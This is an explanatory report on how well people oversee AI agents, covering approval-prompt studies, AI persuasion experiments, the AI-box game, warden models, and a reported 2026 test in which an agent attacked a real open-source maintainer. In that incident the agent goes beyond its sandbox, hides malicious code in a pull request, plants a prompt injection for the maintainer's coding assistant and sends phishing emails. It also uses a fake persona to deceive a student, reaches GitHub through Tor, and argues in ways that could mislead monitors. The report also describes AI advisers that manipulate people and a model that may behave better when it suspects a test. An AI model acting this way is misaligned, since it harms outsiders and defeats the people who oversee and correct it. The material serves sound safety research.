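People catch more dangerous actions when reviewing is their only task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 unpaid volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the legitimate ones.

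That is more than three times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. It is still poor, and neither rarity nor fatigue can explain it, since half the requests were unsafe and the volunteers weren't at the end of a long day. Often the approval prompt lacked the evidence they needed. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, but the request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the full invoices. Even with the most helpful display in the experiment, which connected the request to those earlier steps, volunteers approved 24% of the unsafe requests.

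Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget, or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. Yan compared three arrangements:

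- 34 people decided on every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and about 6% of the necessary actions.
- 44 people decided only on actions that a model referred to them. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, and people approved 46% of them.
- 35 people first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach.

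The agent proposed 245 overreach actions to the people with standing rules, and 148 of them took effect. A person had approved 133 of these, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The high share approved by a person is weaker evidence against human oversight than it looks, because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most overreach could take effect only with their approval.

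More surprising is how readily they gave it. They approved 67% of the overreach that reached them as a prompt, compared with 40% among the people who decided on everything. Yan could not determine why, because the people with rules saw only the requests that their own rules had sent back to them. They did not always follow their own stated wishes, either. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never do such a thing, but then received a prompt about it, and in 24 of them the participant approved. (Yan recruited some of the people with rules after the random assignment had ended, but the weaker blocking also appeared among those recruited before.)

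Overreach includes actions that aren't dangerous. Of the 34 people who decided on everything, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were probably reasonable changes of mind. Nobody had real money or data at stake, and participants finished in about 11 minutes on average, too soon to get very tired. Yan's most useful finding for security is that people who received referrals from the model approved almost half of the cases of overreach, even though the model had picked out every one.

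People notice less when they are using an agent than when they are judging its requests. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, to do with agents that had been secretly compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. With only a general warning at the start, participants reported something in 8.6% of cases, even counting those who were unsure. When an alert interrupted their work as the suspicious output appeared, the figure rose to 25%. Technical professionals did no better than other people. People who notice nothing have no reason to refuse an action, but the study measured awareness rather than refusals, so 8.6% is not a catch rate.

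### Prompts that nobody reads

Outside experiments, people never get to review some dangerous actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that misused files. Most came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

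Human review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt did not contain enough information for the user to decide whether to approve the action. A few involved both problems. In one case, the agent asked permission to run a setup script with an ordinary name, and by approving it the user authorised whatever code the script contained.

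These reports cannot give a catch rate, because an engineer who refuses a bad command has nothing to report. They are more useful for learning how review fails. Cases where the prompt was waived outnumber those where it was uninformative by more than two to one. In 83% of the reports that included when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately. This suggests that people recognise a deleted folder more easily than a command that will delete one, although users who never noticed the harm would not have reported it. Noticing promptly was often not enough to undo the harm, and in 40% of the reports with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

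Practitioners report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about approval prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

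People may be less careful with risky requests than they say they are. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, they may click through routine requests and save their attention for risky ones, which would make a 97% approval rate sensible. But in Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a planted command that deserved a harder look. Survey respondents may remember themselves as more careful than they are, and people who volunteer for a survey about permissions may be unusually interested in them.

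Catch rates do not show whether an agent obeys a refusal. One interviewee described refusing several of an agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The experiments count every refusal as a success, but a refusal protects people only if the agent does not get the same result another way.

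### A month of prompts

If an engineer answers 100 prompts a day, which fits Anthropic's estimate of "dozens or hundreds", they see 2,000 over 20 working days. Trębacz and colleagues describe an OpenAI sample in which the automated reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests, or about 1%. That count may include needless refusals and leaves out any danger the reviewer missed, so it is only a rough guide to the share of prompts that are dangerous. Assuming a share of 1%, the engineer sees 20 dangerous prompts, and the number that get through is 20 × (1 − catch rate).

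| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous actions that get through, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 19.0 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 17.3 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 16.6 |
| Classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests | 19% | 16.2 |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 45% | 11.0 |
| People without a software background who decided on every action | 59.6% | 8.1 |
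| Classifier on 52 real cases | 83% | 3.4 |
| Classifier on the testers' commands | 89% | 2.2 |

The rows cover different kinds of danger, so they can't be used to rank the reviewers. The testers' rows are the closest match for an engineer busy with other work. At a false refusal rate of 0.4%, the classifier would also block about 8 of the month's 1,980 harmless actions.

If only 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the engineer faces two dangerous actions in the month. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.136², or about 98%. At the classifier's catch rate of 89%, it is 1 − 0.89², or about 21%. A company with 50 such engineers would face 100 dangerous actions a month. It could expect about 86 to get through at the testers' rate and 11 at the classifier's.

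These calculations assume that dangerous actions happen accidentally and at random, and that the prompt describes the action truthfully. But attackers can falsify what a prompt displays, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reported in December 2025, so even an engineer who reads every word may approve a dangerous action.

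## Can an AI system talk its guard into giving way?

An engineer who reads a permission prompt carefully and recognises the danger may still click "allow" if given a good enough reason. Con artists have long exploited this. Until recently the persuader was a person, but an AI agent can now argue for its own request, at whatever length and as often as the system permits.

### Knowing the rule and breaking it

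In 1966, Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses who worked night shifts at an American psychiatric hospital. A stranger telephoned each nurse, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, and ordered 20 mg of a drug called Astroten for a patient, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules forbade nurses to give medicine on a telephoned order, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 set out to give it anyway. The pills were sugar, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before they reached the patient.

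Interviews afterwards showed that about half of the 21 nurses had not noticed the overdose, so inattention was partly to blame. The rest had noticed it but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The rule against telephone orders stopped hardly anyone, because doctors routinely gave such orders and became annoyed when a nurse refused.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison can't measure how far people overrate their own firmness, because these were different people, mostly students, and they weren't on the phone with an impatient doctor. Still, it suggests that companies may not be able to find out whether their staff would resist pressure by asking them.

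Later studies found much less obedience under other conditions. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. They used the name of a real physician at the hospital and left the nurses free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the dose. Because the researchers changed all three conditions at once, we can't tell which of them mattered. Working with colleagues doesn't always prevent obedience, either. In a 2020 simulation of emergency care for children, 24 of 48 teams followed a senior physician's incorrect drug order.

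The same variation appears in Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% went on to the maximum voltage. How far people obeyed depended on the set-up, including their distance from the experimenter and whether a group pressed them to disobey. Resistance to pressure therefore seems to depend more on the post a person holds than on a fixed trait. Hofling's nurses, for example, were in a hurry, could not check who was calling and did not know the drug.

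A guard who refuses a request must also keep refusing when it is repeated. In September 2022, an attacker tried to log in to the ride-hailing company Uber with a contractor's password, probably bought after malicious software infected the contractor's own device. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), these requests blocked the attacker at first, but the attacker kept trying and the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then got into several employees' accounts and downloaded internal messages and information from a tool that the finance team used for invoices. Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' accounts or changed its code.

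Uber did not explain why the contractor gave in, but repeated requests may have been enough without any argument. Someone who has an independent 98% chance of refusing each request has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of accepting at least one of 50. The same arithmetic applies when an AI agent can reword a refused request and send it again.

### The AI-box experiment

Long before AI systems could hold a persuasive conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no human guard could contain a sufficiently intelligent AI. People often suggested to him that developers keep a powerful AI in a "box", hardware whose only link to the world is a text channel to its developers, until they were convinced it was safe. He answered that "humans are not secure", because an AI that thinks faster and better than any person would make its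 guard want to open the box. His opponents replied that a guard can always say no. In 2002 he offered to settle the matter by playing the AI himself.

If an ordinary person can persuade a determined gatekeeper to give way using only text, a far more capable AI should be able to do so too. A person's failure, however, is little evidence of what the AI could do.

The two players meet in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, but may lie freely and decides the result of every test inside the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can provide one and declare that it works. The gatekeeper must keep talking until time is up, but may resist with good logic, bad logic or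 flat refusal, and may step out of character. The gatekeeper must decide without consulting anyone, and if they ask for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. Afterwards, neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after playing two games, for which the players had agreed just to the time limit and secrecy. He reports that he voluntarily followed the AI player's half of the rules in those games. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both let him out, though he would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for holding out.

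*Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes three more games in much less detail. By then people were offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let the AI out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two, bringing the total to three releases in five games. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. All he has disclosed about his method is that it involved no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way".

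Other people have played the game, with mixed results. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins in 2013, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage also reported three losses that year, and believed that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception was a "statistical anomaly". In early 2024, Datawitch, a software engineer who had thought it impossible to lose, gave in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake, and described the experience as exhausting in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024). Several commenters on that post said they had once won as gatekeeper, one of them "with ease". One wondered whether such wins usually go unreported because nobody finds them interesting.

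### How much the games prove

Outsiders have to take the players' word for nearly everything. Yudkowsky insisted on secrecy because he thought readers of a transcript would decide that the argument could never have worked on them, overlooking that he might have used a different one. His point about readers is fair, but secrecy also removes any way to detect a staged result. In the discussion of Datawitch's game, one sceptic suggested that a gatekeeper might have accepted a bribe or wanted to alarm people about AI. A commenter in *About the AI Box Experiment* objected that everything rested on Yudkowsky's assurances. One remedy is to let a third person read the conversation in confidence. Someone did this for the game that Tuxedage won as the AI, and confirmed that both players had followed the rules.

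The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's first two opponents cared enough about superintelligent AI to argue over how to contain it, and such people may be unusually willing to accept an argument's conclusion, whatever it is. A night guard with no interest in the subject might be harder to persuade. But AI companies probably recruit many of their staff from people who enjoy such arguments, which weakens this objection as a defence of human oversight.

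Nobody in these games believed that giving in would endanger the world. A commenter in *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment* considered the game trivially easy for any gatekeeper who actually wants to win, and after Datawitch's defeat another offered to bet at least $10,000 against $1,000 on holding out. Yudkowsky's record is weak evidence for this objection. He won both games played for small sums and only one of the three played for large sums, but with three wins in five games, he would win both of the small-sum games 30% of the time even if the money made no difference. Datawitch replied that the game is also easier for the gatekeeper than the real task would be, because it lasts hours instead of a working life and the opponent is only human.

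Using a human in place of the AI makes a gatekeeper's victory almost worthless as evidence of safety. It does not make a gatekeeper's defeat fully convincing either. Datawitch's opponent was a housemate who knew Datawitch well, and people may give way to a friend for reasons that would not apply to a machine. (Datawitch's answer was that an AI with access to someone's old messages would know them just as well.)

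Despite these objections, the reports are modestly useful. If they are honest, they show that some people who were certain no words could persuade them were wrong about themselves, as most of Hofling's 33 respondents might have been. A person can always say no, but that does not predict what they will do. We can't calculate a release rate from the games, because nobody knows how many took place. The games also can't show how a guard would do with ordinary safeguards, because the rules don't let the guard check a claim, wait a week or ask a colleague.

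Delaying a release might matter a good deal. After some thought, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage no longer stood by the decision, and described it as something like a phase. A temporary change of mind is enough for an attacker if one person can immediately take an irreversible step. If the release had taken effect the next day, this gatekeeper would have had time to cancel it.

Companies now routinely connect their AI systems to the internet instead of keeping them in a sealed box. But people still act as gatekeepers when they decide whether to release a model, widen an agent's permissions or accept its code.

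### Language models against paid persuaders

Controlled experiments avoid the secrecy and the missing results. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment with 1,242 people recruited online. Of these, 888 answered ten questions each, choosing between two answers on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for being right. The other 354 were persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker gave the answer they argued for. Quiz takers either worked alone, chatted with a human persuader, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader, human or AI, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

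Quiz takers gave the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a human did. They gave the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a human did. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, so it is more informative to compare them with people working alone, who answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. With Claude arguing for the wrong answer, this fell to 55.1%. Claude therefore turned about one in five otherwise correct answers into wrong ones, while human persuaders did this to about one in nine.

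Claude began the quiz about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders, and its lead shrank by roughly one point with each further question. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude was arguing for the wrong answer. People evidently learn to trust an adviser less after catching it arguing for something false. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%.

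This is less reassuring for security than it sounds, because Claude had to argue for a falsehood on about half of the questions, and frequent falsehoods damage credibility. If an agent gave honest advice for months and then misled its overseer once, the overseer would have no earlier deception to learn from. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v3, which was no more persuasive than humans overall but was better than they were at arguing for wrong answers.

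The quiz's human persuaders were paid amateurs. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for stronger human opponents for AI, and ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was an AI, and compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

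| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, 4 of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 275 people individually, and none did better than the AI's average.

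The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words, each sent after a pause of about a minute and a half. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more such claims shifted opinions further, and whether the claims were true made little difference. People could barely tell when a partner was making things up. The correlation between a partner's share of false claims and people's impression that the partner had lied was only 0.05.

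An overseer who has only the agent's account to go on should therefore not expect to notice when it lies. Restricting the agent to short, slow messages may help, but it would still be as persuasive as a very good human debater. Such limits could also remove facts that the overseer needs, as in the experiment where volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests they saw in short prompts.

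Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would act on what they heard. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, while talking to the AI increased them by 21.3%. Months later, the effect on a new donation had disappeared, and the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters much less to an attacker who needs someone's approval the same day than to a political campaign.

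### From an opinion to a broken rule

A shift of 13 points on an opinion scale does not mean that an overseer is 13% more likely to approve something dangerous. An overseer must either approve or refuse, and someone who moves from 5 to 18 on a scale of willingness will still refuse. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. This is the closest result to a changed decision, but changing sides had no consequences for the participants.

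A trained employee is better equipped to resist persuasion than a quiz participant. They can lose the argument and still refuse, because the rule applies either way. They could lose their job for breaking it, while a participant loses only pennies for a wrong answer. They can also stop the conversation, look up the facts and ask someone else, which the experimenters mostly prevented to keep the comparison clean.

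Other differences favour the AI. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers, whereas an engineer may have worked with the same coding agent for months and found it reliable. The agent may also have produced the test results on which the engineer bases the decision. And many important decisions do not require anyone to break a rule. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes a research director who gives up a promising safety project because an AI system has misled them about the project's prospects. The director is entitled to make that decision, so they are never asked to break a rule, which might have alerted them that something was wrong.

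Levy and colleagues split the risk into steps, which helps to show how little the experiments cover. Someone has to face a decision that could weaken control over an AI system, and discuss it with an AI. The AI has to try to mislead them, the attempt has to work, and the decision has to take effect without a colleague overruling it. Suppose a company's staff face 200 such decisions a year and discuss half of them with an AI system. If it tries to mislead them in 1% of those discussions, succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and colleagues let half of the resulting decisions stand, the company will make

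200 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

bad decisions a year, or one every ten years. An AI that is twice as persuasive would double that. One that tried to mislead people in half of the discussions, with no more skill than before, would cause five bad decisions a year.

All these inputs are invented, and the experiments measure only the chance that an attempt works, in settings unlike a workplace. Levy and colleagues expect today's leading models to attempt manipulation very rarely unless someone instructs them to, although one pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code in July 2026. They also point out that a specious argument can make the listener more suspicious. They asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios, from a chief executive who relaxes safety standards to an engineer who helps to steal model weights, and the researchers disagreed widely about where such persuasion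 is most dangerous.

### A second AI that warns the person

If people can't tell when an AI is misleading them, another AI might be able to warn them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a "warden", a language model that reads the conversation as it happens and privately warns the person. The warden cannot block or rewrite anything, and the person can ignore its warnings.

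The researchers recruited 120 people online, and each made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which strategy to present to a board, which fund to invest in, and which files a coding agent could access. In two of the four, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal. The coding agent, for example, was supposed to set up a website but tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory. In the half of the design without a warden, the adviser got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time. With a warden, it did so 30.4% of the time.

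The 65.4% figure overstates the effect of persuasion, because some people would have picked the worse fund or the weaker candidate unaided. The drop to 30.4% is more trustworthy, because wardens were assigned at random. The drop was 39 percentage points for file access, 45 for the investment, 38 for the board meeting and 19 for hiring. The study was too small to distinguish the hiring result from chance.

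The warden also raised false alarms. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the choice. The false alarms did less damage when an honest coding agent asked for access to a folder. People seldom refused outright and usually offered to upload particular files or paste in the relevant text, which a security team would probably welcome.

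A warden need not be as capable as the AI it watches. The model that warned people in the experiment was weaker than the one that tried to manipulate them. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which a language model took the person's place. Manipulative advisers succeeded in 34.7% of the conversations without a warden, 13.5% of those with a weak warden and 10.8% of those with a warden as capable as the adviser. If a company has good reason to trust an older model but not a newer one, it could therefore use the older model to watch the newer one. The simulated figures are a rough guide at best, because no single model made decisions much like those of the human participants.

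The experiment doesn't show why the warnings worked. People may have followed the advice, or the presence of a warden may have made them more cautious, in which case the effect could wear off once warnings become routine. The participants were also not employees under pressure to finish a job.

A determined adversary could also try to persuade the warden, which has to read the adversary's messages to do its work, unlike Anthropic's classifier, which never sees the agent's own messages. Even without fooling the warden, an adversary could try again. If each attempt on a warned person succeeds 30.4% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.696³, or about 66%. That is roughly the success rate of a single attempt against people who had no warden.

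## What happened when an AI agent pressed real people to accept malicious code?

In late July 2026, an AI agent tried similar methods on people who, unlike the participants in those experiments, had not agreed to take part in a study. They also did not know that an AI system was writing to them. The agent was part of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI disclosed the case a week later in its *Incident Report*.

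The test was a common security exercise in which an agent must find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full capabilities, the institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The institute counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the test, spread across 10 of the runs.

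| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which ran on Mythos 5.

### The agent's plan

This agent first tried to solve the exercise within the simulated network, and failed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it then noticed a machine in the network contacting GitHub, and searched the site for a project whose software the machine might download. It chose a developer who had nothing to do with the test, wrongly inferring that it could take over its target machine by corrupting the developer's software. SC Media traces the mistake to the developer's email address, which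 used a domain that also appeared in the test network's records.

Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker tampers with a program to reach the people who use it. The program was myNetwork, a tool for scanning networks. It is open-source, so anyone can read its code and propose changes, but a change takes effect only if the project's maintainer accepts it. The agent opened a GitHub account under an invented name and submitted a pull request with malicious code hidden in it.

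The agent also tried to bypass the maintainer's judgement. It planted a prompt injection for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. It sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads, hoping to get a login that would let it accept the change itself. A maintainer who recognised the pull request as malicious could still have lost control of the project by opening a malicious file. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the whole attempt lasted 34 hours.

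### The student who objected

The first person known to have recognised the danger was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who had no duty to look for it. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to help with so that he could show employers some work. When he came across the pull request, he warned on the project's page that it contained hidden malware. He told his story to Reuters, whose report NDTV published as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*.

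The agent replied from the account that had submitted the code and insisted that the change was harmless. It altered the code and said the suspicious part was left over from private testing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the supposed correction contained a new version of the malicious code. The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as "Lena Brandt", an engineer in Germany who used the program. "Brandt" said she had reviewed the change herself and found nothing wrong with it.

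To anyone reading the page, it now looked as if two programmers with detailed explanations disagreed with one student. Demir believed both were people, and told Reuters that their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". As in the experiments on persuasion, he had no reliable way to tell from the messages alone who was being honest.

Demir checked the code by running it in an isolated environment on his own computer and asking Anthropic's Claude to help him assess it. Both steps confirmed his first impression, and he stood by his warning. The maintainer eventually agreed that the code was malicious and closed the pull request for security reasons.

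Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that when a GitHub user tested code the agent had posted by running it in an isolated container, the agent briefly gained full control inside the container and looked for GitHub logins. It found none and did not get out of the container. On an ordinary computer with saved passwords, the same test might have given the agent access to an account.

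Claude, a chatbot from the same company as the attacking model, gave Demir a correct second opinion, much as the wardens did in the advice experiment. But relying on Claude also carried a risk, because the agent had already tried to hijack one AI assistant. Having two checks protected Demir better than asking Claude alone would have.

### The alarm inside the institute

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get past GitHub's restrictions on new accounts. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious pull request, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

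The agent was still running when it argued with Demir, so he must have raised his warning before the institute stopped it. His warning helped protect the project, but he took his opponent for a human hacker and could not have switched it off. Staff stopped the agent because of a separate alarm from the monitoring, which reacted to the type of traffic and could not have shown the maintainer whether the code was safe.

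UK AISI was also somewhat lucky that the agent used a conspicuous network. The institute acknowledges that its general-purpose monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that a system built to watch the evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before the alert.

UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm and partly credited human review and good security practice. It judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on vigilant people rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

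### How far the test conditions explain the attack

Open internet access made the attack possible, and the agent ran without the safety filters that Anthropic's general-release models have for ordinary users. In some runs, the institute also mistakenly gave the agent instructions written for a different version of the exercise, which led it to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the rules. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models trained to behave well would not need that instruction.

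The conditions explain only part of what happened, though. In some runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise as intended. No one had instructed them to deceive anyone.

Since the incident, the institute has stopped providing open internet access as standard in its cyber tests (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). It is also adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

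### The October investigations

On 23 October 2026, the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations into why the agent attacked people who had no part in the test. In its reasoning, the agent had called its targets "personas", as if the institute had invented them, although at one point it judged that GitHub itself was probably real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. An agent that works for many hours produces more text than its model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model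 carry on, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules, but even with all 16 it attacked in every trial. When the researchers also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. A direct prohibition therefore reduced attacks far more than evidence about the victim did. The institute had issued no such prohibition in July. Still, 12% is a high failure rate for a direct order, and with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

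An overseer might reasonably ask an agent whether its plan would hurt anyone. If the agent answers that an attack would be wrong, the overseer will probably conclude that it does not intend one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would cause harm. (The size of this gap depended on the wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models clearly showed it.)

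Reading the agent's reasoning may not help much more. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit thought about harm. When Mythos 5 explained why its targets must be simulated, it often argued badly. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this pattern motivated reasoning and warn that a monitor may accept the justification and let the action pass.

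According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately. But after an earlier incident of its own, the company had concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did there, because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified. The institute's test did not use Anthropic's monitoring, so the July incident doesn't show whether that monitoring would have caught the behaviour.

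Constantin reports that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". When Anthropic replayed the incident from a point shortly before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These figures may overstate progress. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that one newer model, Opus 5.5, did better in their own experiment partly because it noticed that it might be in a test. A model that refrains for that reason might act differently when it believes nobody is testing it. The institute has given its records to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for further review.

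### The XZ Utils attack

Human attackers had already used fake supporters to pressure a maintainer, and they were more patient and more successful. XZ Utils is a set of open-source tools for compressing data, and almost every computer that runs the Linux operating system includes it. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements.

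In the spring of 2022, other little-known accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that he was dealing with long-term mental health problems and reminded them that maintaining it was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases. Investigators later concluded that the complaining accounts were probably part of the plot. Nobody has publicly identified the people behind any of the accounts.

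In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils containing a back door. It would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely. Several test editions of Linux adopted this version. About five weeks later, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database when he noticed that remote logins on his machine took half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, before the back door had reached the stable editions that most organisations use. He later said that finding it had required a lot of coincidences.

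Collin's consent was the barrier in this case, and it failed. For a long time the contributions were sound, so he could have inspected any one of them and found nothing wrong. The attackers wanted his trust, and once they had it, they no longer needed him to approve the malicious code.

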